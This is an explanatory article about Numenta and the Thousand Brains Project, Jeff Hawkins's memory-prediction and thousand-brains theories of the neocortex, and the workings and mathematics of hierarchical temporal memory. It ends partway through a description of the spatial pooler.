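# Numenta, the Thousand-Brains Theory and the Thousand Brains Project

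## Who are Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project, and what are they trying to do?

Numenta is a small company in Redwood City, California. Jeff Hawkins, Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George founded it in 2005 to work out how the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, produces intelligence, and to build machines on the same principles. The Thousand Brains Project is a non-profit that started inside Numenta and separated from it in January 2025. Its main product is Monty, an open-source system that learns objects by moving a sensor over them. Both organisations build on the theory that Hawkins and his colleagues have developed since the early 2000s.

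Numenta applies the theory to deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT and most other current AI, in which engineers train large networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data. The company wants to make these networks cheaper to run. The Thousand Brains Project is trying to build a different kind of AI that learns by moving and sensing. Hawkins has also concluded from the theory that deep learning is not a path to real intelligence, and that AI modelled on the neocortex would pose no existential risk.

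### The neocortex and its repeating unit

The human neocortex is about two and a half millimetres thick and heavily folded, so that a large area fits inside the skull. It handles perception, language and planning. Older parts of the brain beneath it, such as the brainstem and the hypothalamus, keep the body running, and Hawkins attributes drives and emotions to them.

Anatomists divide the neocortex into six layers, numbered from the surface down, that differ in the type and density of their cells. Each layer has typical connections, though the real wiring is much messier than this summary. Signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and arrive mostly in layer 4. Cells in layers 2 and 3 send their output to other patches of neocortex. Layer 5 cells send theirs to older structures that help control movement, and many layer 6 cells send theirs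 back to the thalamus. Even visual regions have this layer 5 output. Hawkins emphasizes this because it suggests that the whole neocortex contributes to moving the body as well as to sensing.

Roughly three-quarters of the neurons in the sheet are pyramidal neurons, whose cell bodies look like small cones. A pyramidal neuron receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites. When enough signals arrive within a short time, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a single long fibre, its axon, to other cells. The junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron is called a synapse, and one pyramidal neuron has thousands of them. A pulse that reaches a synapse releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell slightly more or less likely to fire. Most neuroscientists think learning consists largely of synapses forming, disappearing, strengthening and weakening.

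All of Numenta's work is organised around an idea from Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In 1957 he reported the results of pushing a fine electrode into the part of a cat's neocortex that deals with touch. As the electrode went straight down through the layers, the cells he recorded from responded to the same area of the body and the same kind of stimulation, such as a light touch on the skin or pressure on a joint. When he moved the electrode a short distance sideways, the kind of stimulation could change abruptly. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex consists of narrow vertical units running through all the layers, which he called columns.

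In a 1978 essay, Mountcastle went much further. The neocortex looks broadly similar throughout, so he argued that every column carries out the same basic operation. On this view, one region handles vision because its input comes from the eyes and another handles touch because its input comes from the skin, but both process their input in the same way. Evolution would then have enlarged the human neocortex mostly by adding copies of a unit that already worked.

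Some later experiments fit the proposal well. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT rerouted the nerves from the eyes of newborn ferrets towards the region that normally handles hearing, and cells there came to respond to visual features such as the orientation of a line. However, regions differ visibly (the motor region has hardly any layer 4), and neuroscientists still dispute whether the column is a unit of computation or only a handy way to describe the tissue.

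Neuroscientists also use the word "column" for patches of quite different sizes. Mountcastle described columns made up of many minicolumns, which are strands of about a hundred neurons. Hawkins's columns are large, and in the forum thread *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, the Thousand Brains Project said they have about 100,000 neurons each and that a human neocortex has about 150,000 of them. That makes 15 billion neurons, close to the usual estimate of about 16 billion for the human cerebral cortex.

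Mountcastle's proposal appeals to engineers because it would save them work. If one algorithm repeats across the whole neocortex, nobody needs to reverse-engineer vision, touch and language separately. A researcher who understood one column would have most of what is needed to understand them all, and a programmer could write one module and copy it. If the proposal is wrong, or only loosely true, much of this advantage disappears.

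### Grid cells and path integration

The theory also draws on grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the neocortex that most anatomists class as older. The laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser in Trondheim, Norway, described these cells in rats in 2005. A grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches any of many regularly spaced spots, which form a lattice of triangles across the floor. The pattern persists in the dark, so it cannot depend on sight alone. The likely explanation is path integration, in which the animal tracks its location by adding up its own movements.

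A woman walks from a door down a dark corridor. She takes nine steps forward and two back, and she knows she is seven steps from the door although she has seen and touched nothing on the way. This is called path integration. Suppose her brain has one group of grid cells whose activity repeats every three steps and another whose activity repeats every four. At step seven, the first group is one step into its cycle, as it would be at steps one, four and ten. The second group is three steps into its cycle, as it would be at steps three and eleven. Of the twelve positions from the door (step zero) to step eleven, only step seven fits both groups. A few small repeating patterns can therefore identify one place among many. Real grid cells do this in two dimensions, with several different spacings.

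Errors in step-counting build up, and the woman would correct her estimate when her hand met a door frame she recognised. Hawkins proposes that every cortical column does something similar, estimating location from movement and correcting the estimate with sensory input. It would use cells like grid cells to track, for instance, where a fingertip is on a cup, as a rat's grid cells track where the rat is in a room. The cup would then have its own reference frame, a coordinate system in which its parts have locations relative to one another. The discovery of grid cells in the entorhinal cortex does not establish this hypothesis about the neocortex.

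### From Palm to the Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins came to neuroscience from the computer industry. He took an engineering degree at Cornell in 1979 and joined GRiD Systems, a maker of portable computers, in 1982. In 1986 he began graduate work in biophysics at the University of California, Berkeley, but the university rejected his proposal for a doctorate on a theory of the neocortex. He returned to industry and founded Palm in January 1992. Dubinsky soon joined as chief executive. The PalmPilot, a pocket organiser that went on sale in 1996, sold more than a million units in eighteen months. In 1998 the pair left to start Handspring, which later made the Treo smartphone.

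Hawkins, now wealthy and well known, returned to brain research. In 2002 he founded the Redwood Neuroscience Institute, a non-profit in Menlo Park that aimed to understand how the human neocortex processes information, according to the Stanford Technology Ventures Program's *Jeff Hawkins*. There he developed the theory he published in *On Intelligence* (2004), which describes the brain as a machine for prediction. The institute later became the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience at Berkeley, which had turned him down.

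Numenta followed in March 2005. *Numenta formed by Jeff Hawkins to apply neuroscience research to computing problems* (2005), in the trade magazine Vision Systems Design, traced the name to the Latin *mentis*, "mind", and described the planned product as a new type of memory architecture for pattern recognition and machine learning. George, the third founder, was an electrical engineer from Stanford and did much of the early work on hierarchical temporal memory, the company's family of learning algorithms. By March 2007 Numenta was offering outside researchers a software package, the Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing. The IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha noted its release in *"Research Release" of Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing* (2007).

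George left in 2010 and founded Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix. Vicarious also hoped to build AI based on the brain, and its backers included Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz. Intrinsic, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, bought Vicarious in 2022, and George and the research division moved to DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory.

Numenta spent most of the 2010s on hierarchical temporal memory and cortical theory. By 2019 its researchers were also publishing on deep learning, trying to build networks that, like the brain, keep only a few neurons active at a time. This work led to a commercial product, launched in September 2023, for running large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. It runs them on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, so businesses don't need specialised chips. Numenta called the product NuPIC, which in 2007 had been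 the name of its research platform for brain-like learning. A second version for the same market came out in May 2024.

Meanwhile, a team inside the company had begun to turn Hawkins's newer theory, set out in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), into working code. In the Thousand Brains Project's video *The Legend of Monty* (2025), Viviane Clay, who leads that work, traces it back to 2021. The video covers the learning modules (which stand in for cortical columns), the protocol they use to exchange messages, and real-world tests before reaching the project's public announcement in 2024.

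The project received outside funding at about the same time. The Gates Foundation's grant record, *Thousand Brains Project* (2024), shows that in May 2024 the foundation committed $2,690,496 over 24 months to develop an AI platform for affordable uses in global health in low- and middle-income countries. Quach (2024), in *The Gates Foundation backs an AI wildcard*, reported that the money went to Numenta, which still housed the project. Hawkins told her that the foundation had approached him because its staff thought AI based on sensing and moving would be useful in global health. Bill Gates had reviewed *A Thousand Brains* in 2021. Quach was unsure that Hawkins's ideas would work out, and she reported his critics' complaint that he prefers grand theory to practical applications.

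In November 2024 Numenta published Monty's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Nellis reported for Reuters in *Numenta, backed by Gates Foundation, releases open-source AI model* that the company hoped the system would need less energy and data than existing technologies. This hope was for future versions, and Numenta described the release as early research code.

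Two months later the project left Numenta. Numenta (2025) announced the separation on 7 January, and the company's home page, *Powerful, Neuroscience-Based AI*, dates the new non-profit from 1 January. In its own announcement, the Thousand Brains Project said that independence would let the team work without commercial distractions, prevent a corporate buyer from shelving the research, and let the project appoint directors who shared its goals. It also said that investors in Numenta's current technology and donors to the project tend to want different things. That last reason was probably the most pressing, because it is awkward for a firm that sells faster deep learning to raise money for a replacement for deep learning.

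The separation was friendly. Numenta promised not to enforce its patents on the project's methods against the non-profit or anyone else who uses them. The two organizations are legally separate but share their most influential thinker, Hawkins, who stayed on Numenta's board, joined the project's board and became its research adviser.

### The two organisations now

Clay, who trained in neuroscience and machine learning, is the project's executive director. When the project separated from Numenta, the company said she had a staff of seven full-time employees. She takes the project's independence seriously. Ellingsen, who was writing about the project, once posted some wording on its forum. Clay approved it and added, without being asked, that the project was no longer part of Numenta and that she did not speak for the company.

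According to its *FAQ*, the project aims to build a general-purpose system for sensorimotor data, meaning data that record movements together with what the sensors picked up. Robotics is the obvious use, but the team also hopes for more abstract ones, such as navigating the web. In January 2026 Clay reviewed the previous year in the project's *2025 Review / 2026 Direction & Goals* (2026), listing charitable status, two papers, a robot hackathon, contributions from outside programmers and the first time Monty moved a sensor in the real world. For 2026 she planned new core capabilities, more reliable software and a "Solutions Incubator" to encourage outsiders to build applications with Monty.

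The Gates Foundation is the only outside funder that either organisation named when announcing the code release and the separation, and Numenta called its support partial. That fits the size of the grant, which comes to about $1.35 million a year, or some $168,000 for each of eight people (Clay and her seven staff) before paying for equipment, travel or computing. The 24-month grant ended in about May 2026 unless the foundation extended it, and it is unclear who pays for the work after that.

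Numenta's own position is less clear. When the project left, the company said it would keep applying its neuroscience to deep learning, and it named Subutai Ahmad chief executive. It listed 20 employees, but it had listed the same number in November 2024, before Clay's team left, so the figure may have been out of date. Quach reported in 2024 that Numenta's revenue came from partnering with Intel and others to sell machine-learning services to businesses. Dubinsky, once both chief executive and chair, is still a director, according to Twilio's undated profile *Donna Dubinsky*. In May 2026, Business Wire, which carried Numenta's announcements, still showed the January 2025 release as the company's latest news, and there is no reliable later account of its staff, sales or leadership.

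## What did Hawkins's On Intelligence say the brain does?

Hawkins published his first full theory of the neocortex in *On Intelligence* in 2004, a few months before he and his partners founded Numenta. He wrote the book with Sandra Blakeslee, a science writer for the New York Times, and they called the theory the memory-prediction framework. According to the theory, the neocortex is a large memory whose main job is to predict what the senses will pick up next, and a person understands something when those predictions come true.

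Hawkins dates the idea to April 1986, when he sat in his office wondering what a brain does when it understands something without acting on it. He realised that if a blue coffee cup he had never seen appeared in the room, he would notice it at once, without checking the hundreds of other objects there. He concluded that his brain must have been predicting what he would see.

He then imagined somebody secretly altering a person's front door by moving the knob an inch, stiffening the hinges or making the door lighter. The owner would notice within seconds. Hawkins thought this could only mean that every region of the cortex was predicting its next input. That doesn't follow, because the owner's brain could instead recall the old knob after the hand touched the new one and compare the two. Another of the book's examples supports prediction better. When New York stopped running some elevated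 trains, people phoned the police at about the time the trains used to pass and complained that something had woken them. If the story is true, the silence woke them, and since there was no sound to set off a comparison, their brains must have been expecting one.

### What kind of memory?

Hawkins and Blakeslee argue that the brain looks up answers instead of computing them. A neuron needs about five milliseconds to fire and recover, so in the half second a person needs to spot a cat in a photograph, the signal can pass through a chain of only about a hundred neurons. They claim that no computer, however many processors it has, could do anything useful in a hundred steps.

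That argument is much less convincing now. Image-recognition networks with a few dozen layers can identify cats, and each layer does its arithmetic in parallel. The brain's speed shows that it works in few steps with many cells at once, but it could still be computing.

According to *On Intelligence*, the cortex stores patterns in sequences, which is why most people can recite the alphabet forwards but struggle to do it backwards. It recalls a whole pattern from a part, so a parent who sees a child's shoes under a curtain pictures the child. It also stores patterns in a form that survives changes of detail, which the book calls an invariant representation. A friend's face casts a different image on the eye at every distance and angle, yet we recognize it as the same face. The artificial associative memories of the time could complete a face from half of it, but they failed if every dot in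 the picture moved five pixels to the left. The cortex also arranges its memories in a hierarchy, in which letters make up words and words make up sentences.

### A melody, note by note

The book's favourite example is "Over the Rainbow". The tune starts by going up an octave, then down a semitone, then down a major third (four semitones). Judy Garland sang it in A flat, but most listeners would recognise it just as easily in D, where every note is different, so their memory must hold the intervals between the notes.

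Suppose a pianist plays the melody in D. The first two notes are a D and the D an octave above. The next stored interval, a semitone down, specifies a note only when the listener's brain combines it with the D just heard, which gives C sharp. A major third down from there is A, which the listener hears in his head before the pianist plays it.

Hawkins and Blakeslee propose a circuit for this. In their simplified version, each cortical column stands for one interval, such as C sharp down to A, though they admit that a real brain would spread the work over many columns. A higher region, whose cells represent the whole tune, sends down a signal for "major third down". This makes layer 2 cells fire in every column that stands for a major third down, whatever its starting note. Meanwhile, the C sharp partly excites the layer 4 cells of every column whose interval starts on C sharp. Only the column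 for C sharp down to A receives both signals. A layer 6 cell in that column then fires, and its firing is the prediction that A comes next.

The columns learn to do this through practice. Layer 1, at the surface of the cortex, consists mostly of fibres. Some come from higher regions and carry the identity of the tune. Others come through the thalamus and carry a slightly delayed record of which columns were just active. Whenever a column fires, its active layer 1 synapses grow stronger. After enough repetitions, these synapses can make the column's cells fire before the sound arrives.

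If the pianist plays B flat instead of A, the column for C sharp down to B flat becomes active without any advance signal, and some cells in its layer 3 signal this to the next region up. In a column that correctly predicted its input, neighbouring cells stop these layer 3 cells from firing. Other cells, in layer 2, stay active for as long as the tune goes as expected, and the book calls their combined activity the "name" of the sequence. The higher region therefore receives one steady signal during a familiar tune, plus a signal when anything unexpected happens.

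The higher region then tries to fit the B flat into its own, longer sequences. If the pianist has moved on to another song in a medley, for example, the region sends down the name of that song, and the lower region uses it to make predictions. If nothing fits, the higher region passes the B flat up another level. Input that no region can account for reaches the hippocampus, a structure beneath the neocortex that people need to form new memories. Hawkins regards the hippocampus as the top of the hierarchy.

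The same traffic would explain other experiences. A person can plan a speech while walking through a familiar room because the room occupies only the lowest regions. In a foreign country, surprises keep reaching the highest regions and leave little capacity for the speech. With practice, memories of simple things re-form at lower levels. A child first needs most of the visual hierarchy to recognise a letter, but a practised reader handles letters near the bottom, which frees the higher regions for words and phrases.

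Anatomists had already established the main routes up and down the cortex, but the naming circuit was a guess, which Hawkins described as his current favourite among several possibilities. He also left out the hard problem of how a region sorts its messy input into notes before it can learn a sequence of them. He wrote that this process is poorly understood and assumed that it had already happened.

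### Prediction as the test of intelligence

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if its answers in conversation could pass for a person's. The philosopher John Searle objected in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese about a story by following a rulebook. Hawkins sides with Searle. He says that prediction, not behaviour, is the proof of intelligence, because a person lying silently in the dark can understand a great deal. He adds that Searle's room would understand Chinese if it contained a memory like the cortex's, able to predict the next characters and what would happen next in the story.

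This test still depends partly on behaviour, because an outsider can only check what someone predicted by watching their reactions or recording from their brain. It also makes Hawkins's later views harder to defend, because engineers train language models to predict the next piece of a text, so the models do at least part of what he asked of the room. He can reply that their memory is nothing like the cortex's, but then prediction alone is no longer a sufficient test.

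### The earlier theory with equations

The book credits the idea that the brain predicts to earlier researchers, citing Donald MacKay, who wrote in 1956 about machines with an internal response that matches what they receive, and more recent work by Rodolfo Llinás, David Mumford, Rajesh Rao and Stephen Grossberg. Hawkins claimed to be the first to join the pieces into a coherent theory.

Mumford had come close to this idea in 1992, when he suggested that higher sensory regions send predictions down to lower ones, where they cancel the expected part of the input. *Shaping the Cortical Landscape*, a review of feedback in the cortex, explains that only the remainder, the prediction error, then travels back up. Rao and Dana Ballard turned this scheme, which neuroscientists call predictive coding, into a working model of vision in 1999.

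In their model, a small patch of an image is a list of brightnesses, *I*. One level of the network has a list of activities, *r*, and a table of connection strengths, *U*. Its prediction of the image is *Ur*, so its error is *I* − *Ur*. The level above sends down its own prediction of what *r* should be, *r*ₜ. Leaving out a term that keeps activity low, the network repeatedly adjusts *r* by this rule:

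change in *r* = *a* × *U*ᵀ(*I* − *Ur*) + *b* × (*r*ₜ − *r*)

The first part moves the activities towards values that explain the image better. The second moves them towards the higher level's prediction, and *a* and *b* set the weight of each. For example, leaving out the higher level, suppose a single neuron is connected to two pixels with strengths 1 and 2. If its activity is 2, it predicts brightnesses of 2 and 4. The actual brightnesses are 3 and 6, so the errors are 1 and 2. Multiplying each error by its connection strength and adding the results gives 5. If *a* is 0.2, the activity rises by 1, to 3. The neuron now predicts 3 and 6, so both errors are zero. The connection strengths change in response to the same errors, but more slowly.

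Rao and Ballard's model explained why some cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical region to receive signals from the eyes, respond strongly to a short line but weakly to a longer one. Long lines are common in natural scenes, so the higher level predicts them well and leaves the cells little error to signal. The original network had only 20 neurons in the first layer and 32 in the second, and was trained on patches from five photographs. *Sparse deep predictive coding* describes a successor with roughly 500,000 and 800,000 neurons, trained on thousands of images, and *Sparse deep predictive coding captures contour integration capabilities* reports the same drop in activity for long contours. Later researchers could enlarge the model because Rao and Ballard had specified it exactly.

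Predictive coding has also attracted interest as a theory of learning. Franciosini, Boutin and Perrinet (2019) note in an abstract for the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* that it can approximate backpropagation, the standard way of training deep networks, using only changes local to each synapse.

Hawkins's theory also has signals passing both up and down between regions, but it uses predictions differently. Rao and Ballard's 1999 model subtracts predictions from the input, whereas in Hawkins's theory they make cells fire early. The 1999 model accounts for a still image, while Hawkins's cortex anticipates the next item in a sequence, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of "predict". His regions also pass up a stable name along with the surprises. These are real additions, and time in particular became central to Numenta's later algorithms. But the book describes its mechanism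 in words and diagrams, so a programmer would have had to invent much of the detail before testing it.

### How the book's predictions have fared

An appendix to *On Intelligence* lists eleven predictions for neuroscientists to test:

1. Cells in every area of the cortex become more active before an expected event.
2. The more exact the expectation, the closer these cells lie to the first sensory regions.
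3. They lie mainly in layers 2, 3 and 6.
4. Some cells in layers 2 and 3 get their feedback mainly from layer 6 of higher regions.
5. Those cells stay active throughout a learned sequence.
6. Other cells in layers 2 and 3 fire for unexpected input and stay quiet for expected input.
7. The more novel an event, the further up its signal travels.
8. Sudden understanding sets off a cascade of activity down the hierarchy.
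9. Thin dendrites can detect a few synapses firing together.
10. Memories move down the hierarchy with practice.
11. Invariant representations exist in every region.

Hawkins already had an unpublished result supporting the first prediction, from Tony Zador's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor. Cells in a rat's auditory cortex fired when the animal expected a sound, even if none came. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions*, a more recent study in rats, reports neurons that respond when a sound is missing from a predictable sequence. This is good evidence that the cortex forms expectations. But the researchers interpret these neurons as signalling an error, so they are probably not the anticipating cells Hawkins described. Other neurons in the study responded more strongly to unexpected tones, as the sixth prediction requires, and the researchers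 infer that at least some of them signal surprise.

Imaging has given weaker support. Harrison, Stephan and colleagues (2007), in *Extra-classical receptive field effects measured in striate cortex with fMRI*, found that the primary visual cortex was less active when people watched scattered elements move together than when the elements moved incoherently. The elements were too far apart for neighbouring cells to have caused the difference, so the researchers attributed it to feedback from higher regions. *The Role of Foveal Cortex in Discriminating Peripheral Stimuli* describes some studies in which feedback suppressed activity in the same region and others in which feedback increased it. Hawkins's theory can accommodate either result, since a correct prediction makes some cells fire and silences others. Scanners add up the activity of many thousands of cells, so they can't do much to test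 the theory.

The ninth prediction has held up best, because physiologists now widely accept that thin dendrites can respond strongly to a few neighbouring synapses active at the same time. Hawkins said that this prediction was not new, and that the theory would be difficult to keep without it. He presented the fourth and sixth as novel, as far as he knew. The sixth was hardly new, because Mumford's error signals already behaved in much that way. The fourth belongs to Hawkins's theory, but it concerns the naming circuit, the most speculative part of the book.

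### What reviewers made of it

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build general intelligence, called the book excellent for novices and experts alike in *On Biological and Digital Intelligence* (2004). He warned readers not to dismiss Hawkins for being a wealthy entrepreneur. The reviewer on the blog ImperialViolet, in *On Intelligence* (2005), found the book "very dilute" and thought that about half its paragraphs should be cut, but it revived his hope that the brain runs on one general algorithm. Hawkins makes clear that this idea was Mountcastle's.

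Hawkins writes that some of the predictions in the book's appendix could fail without refuting the theory, because the cortex might do the same job another way. He also says that he can't tell what the activity of the "name" cells would look like, which makes it hard for an experimenter to show that they don't exist. A review on the website Fourmilab was therefore too generous when it admired the appendix because each prediction could falsify all or part of the theory, though it also said that much in the book was undoubtedly wrong.

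Neuroscientists had a more specific reason for doubt, which the book discusses at length. Most thought feedback from higher regions only adjusted how responsive cells were in general, because its fibres spread widely through layer 1 and meet the cells below at synapses far from the cell body, where a signal should have little effect. Hawkins needed feedback to be fast and precise, which is why he cared so much about thin dendrites.

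Hawkins also hoped in the book that intelligent machines would be among the hottest areas of technology within ten years, and he expected new companies built on hierarchical memories to become the next Intels and Microsofts. By 2014 AI was attracting a great deal of money, but the excitement was about neural networks, which he had said were the wrong framework.

### What Hawkins kept and what he changed

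Hawkins still holds that the cortex repeats a single algorithm, that prediction is central to how it works, and that distant synapses recognise patterns. Numenta's hierarchical temporal memory grew directly out of the book's account of sequences. Hierarchy matters less in his later thousand-brains theory, in which a single column can learn a whole object. In the 2004 book, a column represented something small, such as one interval or the slant of a line, and a region recognised an object by combining many columns.

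Hawkins already gave movement a role in 2004, arguing that expecting to see one's arm move is what makes it move. But he treated a face as a set of parts that tend to follow one another as the eyes jump around it, so that after a nose the viewer expects an eye or a mouth. To land on the eye, the viewer's gaze has to jump the right distance in the right direction, and both depend on how near the face is and how far it tilts. Hawkins and Blakeslee say that these details get filled in as the prediction travels down the hierarchy, but they don't explain how the cortex works out the distance and direction. Hawkins later proposed that it uses reference frames.

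## How does hierarchical temporal memory work?

Hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM, is Numenta's attempt to turn the theory in *On Intelligence* into software. The name covers two very different sets of algorithms, though it now usually means the second. In the first, which George developed with Hawkins in the company's early years, modules arranged in a tree exchange probabilities. From about 2009 Numenta replaced it with the cortical learning algorithms, which learn sequences in a sheet of simulated cells, only a few of them active at any moment. Hawkins, Dubinsky and their colleague Subutai Ahmad described these in a 2010 white paper. Hawkins and Ahmad published a fuller account of the sequence memory in 2016, along with a theory of why neurons have so many synapses.

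### The first version: probabilities in a tree

*Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) sets out the mathematics of the first version of hierarchical temporal memory. George had seen that Hawkins's theory fitted Bayesian inference, a way of calculating how probable each possible cause of the evidence is.

Their network is a tree of identical modules called nodes. The bottom nodes receive the raw input, such as small patches of an image, and each node sends its output to a parent above it. A node stores coincidence patterns, which are combinations of outputs that arrive from its children at the same moment. It also stores Markov chains, tables that give the probability of one coincidence pattern following another. Each chain represents a typical sequence, such as a line drifting across the patch. A node's output describes its input in terms of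 these chains, so a coincidence pattern higher up the tree combines several short sequences that happen below at the same time.

If one child node gives "line drifting right" a likelihood of 0.6 and its neighbour gives it 0.5, the parent multiplies the two and gives 0.3 to the coincidence pattern that joins them. The parent then uses its Markov chains to combine this figure with evidence from earlier moments, calculates how likely each of its own sequences is, and passes the result up. In the other direction, a node uses its parent's estimate of which sequence is under way to calculate which coincidence pattern should come next, and sends matching expectations to its children. This method is belief propagation, a standard technique for networks of probabilities, which George and Hawkins extended to sequences.

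The learning method was cruder than the inference method. A node could store a random selection of the coincidence patterns in its input, count how often each pattern followed each of the others, and use those counts to group patterns that tended to occur together in time. The equations describe a node that has finished learning. George and Hawkins reported that such networks had recognised patterns in grey-scale images, identified speakers and modelled recordings of human movement.

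This line of work continued outside Numenta. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* derives circuits for the cortex and the thalamus from message passing in a recursive cortical network, a vision model developed at Vicarious, George's next company. Numenta dropped the probabilistic approach and started over with a model of the neuron.

### A neuron that predicts

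A pyramidal neuron responds to an input differently depending on where it arrives, whereas the units in most artificial neural networks add up their weighted inputs and produce an output that depends on the total. Fewer than a tenth of the neuron's synapses lie near the cell body, where they can easily make the neuron fire. The others are farther out on the dendrites, where they matter mostly in groups. If 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses receive pulses within a few milliseconds of one another, the dendrite produces its own electrical spike. The spike raises the voltage of the cell body for perhaps 50 to 200 milliseconds, usually without making the neuron fire.

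Physiologists had established most of this before Hawkins and Ahmad proposed what it was for in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2016). They argued that the raised voltage is a prediction. A group of synapses on a dendrite recognises a pattern of activity that has usually come just before the neuron fires, and the resulting dendritic spike prepares the neuron to fire again. If input then arrives near the cell body, the prepared neuron fires slightly sooner than its neighbours.

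The model neuron in hierarchical temporal memory has three kinds of input. Synapses near the cell body carry the signal from the senses or from a lower region, and only these can make the cell fire. Synapses on the basal dendrites, which spread out around the cell body, come mostly from nearby cells and supply the context. Synapses on the apical dendrites, which reach up towards layer 1, carry feedback from higher regions. Context and feedback can only put the cell into a predicted state.

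Each dendrite consists of segments, and each segment responds when its number of active synapses reaches a threshold. Hawkins and Ahmad gave each simulated neuron 128 basal segments with up to 40 synapses each. They estimated that a real neuron with 6,000 synapses, using about 20 per pattern, could recognise roughly 300 patterns.

A few synapses have to reliably pick out one pattern of activity among thousands of cells, even when some of the cells misfire. This works only if the activity is sparse.

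### The mathematics of sparse patterns

The second version of HTM represents everything as sparse distributed representations, which are long patterns of on and off cells with very few on. A typical pattern has 2,048 cells with 40 on, about 2 per cent. Similar inputs should produce patterns with many of the same cells on, and HTM measures similarity by counting these shared cells, a number called the overlap.

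The number of different patterns with *w* cells on out of *n* is

C(*n*, *w*) = *n*! / (*w*! × (*n* − *w*)!)

where *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. With 40 cells and 4 on, there are 91,390 patterns. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, worked out that 2,048 cells with 40 on give 2.37 × 10⁸⁴, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A code that allowed any number of cells to be on would have vastly more, but no network could use them all. The benefit of sparseness is that unrelated patterns barely touch. Two random patterns of this size share fewer than one cell on average.

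This lets a segment recognise a pattern from a sample of it. Suppose the segment has *s* synapses, each from a cell that is on in the pattern it has learned, and responds when at least *θ* of them are active. A random pattern with *a* cells on might set it off by accident. Ahmad and Hawkins (2016), in *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, give the probability as

P(false match) = Σ C(*s*, *b*) × C(*n* − *s*, *a* − *b*) / C(*n*, *a*), summed over *b* from *θ* to *s*

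The denominator counts all possible patterns. For each overlap *b*, the numerator multiplies the number of ways to choose *b* of the segment's cells by the number of ways to place the remaining active cells elsewhere.

The method fails with small numbers. If three of ten cells are active, there are 120 possible patterns. A segment with synapses to three of the cells, which needs two of those synapses to be active, responds to 22 of these patterns. In 21 of them, one of the three pairs of the segment's cells is active along with one of the seven other cells, and in the remaining pattern all three of the segment's cells are active. The false-match rate is therefore 18 per cent.

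If 40 of 2,048 cells are active and a segment has 20 synapses and a threshold of 15, a random pattern activates an average of 0.4 synapses. There are 15,504 ways to choose 15 of the 20, and about 2.6 × 10⁵⁷ ways to place the other 25 active cells among the 2,028 that the segment ignores. Multiplying these and dividing by the 2.37 × 10⁸⁴ possible patterns gives a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻²³ that a random pattern activates exactly 15 synapses. Overlaps of 16 or more add less than half a per cent to that. At a million random patterns a second, the segment would make a false match about once in two billion years. It would still recognise its own pattern with any five of its 20 cells silent.

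A neuron has to recognise many patterns, and the cost depends on where it stores them. If each pattern has its own segment, the risks simply add up, so a million segments together would produce a false match with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Real synapses probably don't sort themselves so neatly. When several patterns share a segment, a random pattern can set it off by activating a few synapses from each. Ahmad and Hawkins call a mixture of this kind a union. Their equations give these figures for the same 2,048 cells, with 20 synapses for each pattern and a threshold of 15:

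| Patterns on one segment | Synapses, on average | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.7 × 10⁻²³ |
| 2 | 40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 5 | 98 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 | 191 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 20 | 365 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The number of synapses grows slightly more slowly than the number of patterns because some patterns share cells. The risk of a false match rises sharply, and at 20 patterns the segment responds to one random input in 500, which is far too often when thousands of segments are receiving input. A larger population of cells greatly reduces this risk. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate that with 20,000 cells, 100 of them active, a segment holding ten patterns of 25 synapses each has a false-match rate below one in 10¹¹.

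The equations assume that patterns are random, but patterns in the real world are related to one another. Ahmad and Hawkins acknowledge this and leave other distributions to future work. They expect the scheme to survive a fair amount of correlation, which is plausible given the size of the margins. But HTM deliberately gives similar inputs overlapping patterns, so 10⁻²³ is only the chance of confusing two unrelated inputs. Only a test on real data can show how often the network will confuse two similar ones.

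Ahmad and Hawkins also used the equations to estimate how many active synapses a dendrite should need. They varied the other quantities over wide ranges and concluded that the best threshold lies between 9 and 20, close to the measured range of 8 to 20. The agreement is encouraging but weaker than it seems. The lower limit follows from the error rate they chose to tolerate, one in a billion. The upper limit rests on their judgement that the benefit of further synapses would not justify the burden on the cell, and they did not calculate that burden.

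### The spatial pooler

An HTM system turns its input into sparse patterns in two steps. First an encoder, which is code written for each type of data, converts a number, a date or a category into a string of on and off bits. Then the spatial pooler converts the bits into a pattern of active mini-columns, which are groups of cells within a single layer that all respond to the same input. *The HTM Spatial Pooler* (Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins, 2017) describes the spatial pooler in detail.

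Each mini-column has potential synapses from a set of input bits. Every potential synapse has a permanence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents how far the synapse has grown. A synapse with a permanence of 0.5 or above counts as connected and passes on its signal at full strength, while one below 0.5 has no effect. When an input arrives, each mini-column counts its connected synapses from active bits to get its overlap. The mini-columns then compete, and the 2 per cent with the highest overlaps win. In the brain, inhibitory neurons would do this by silencing the cells around them.

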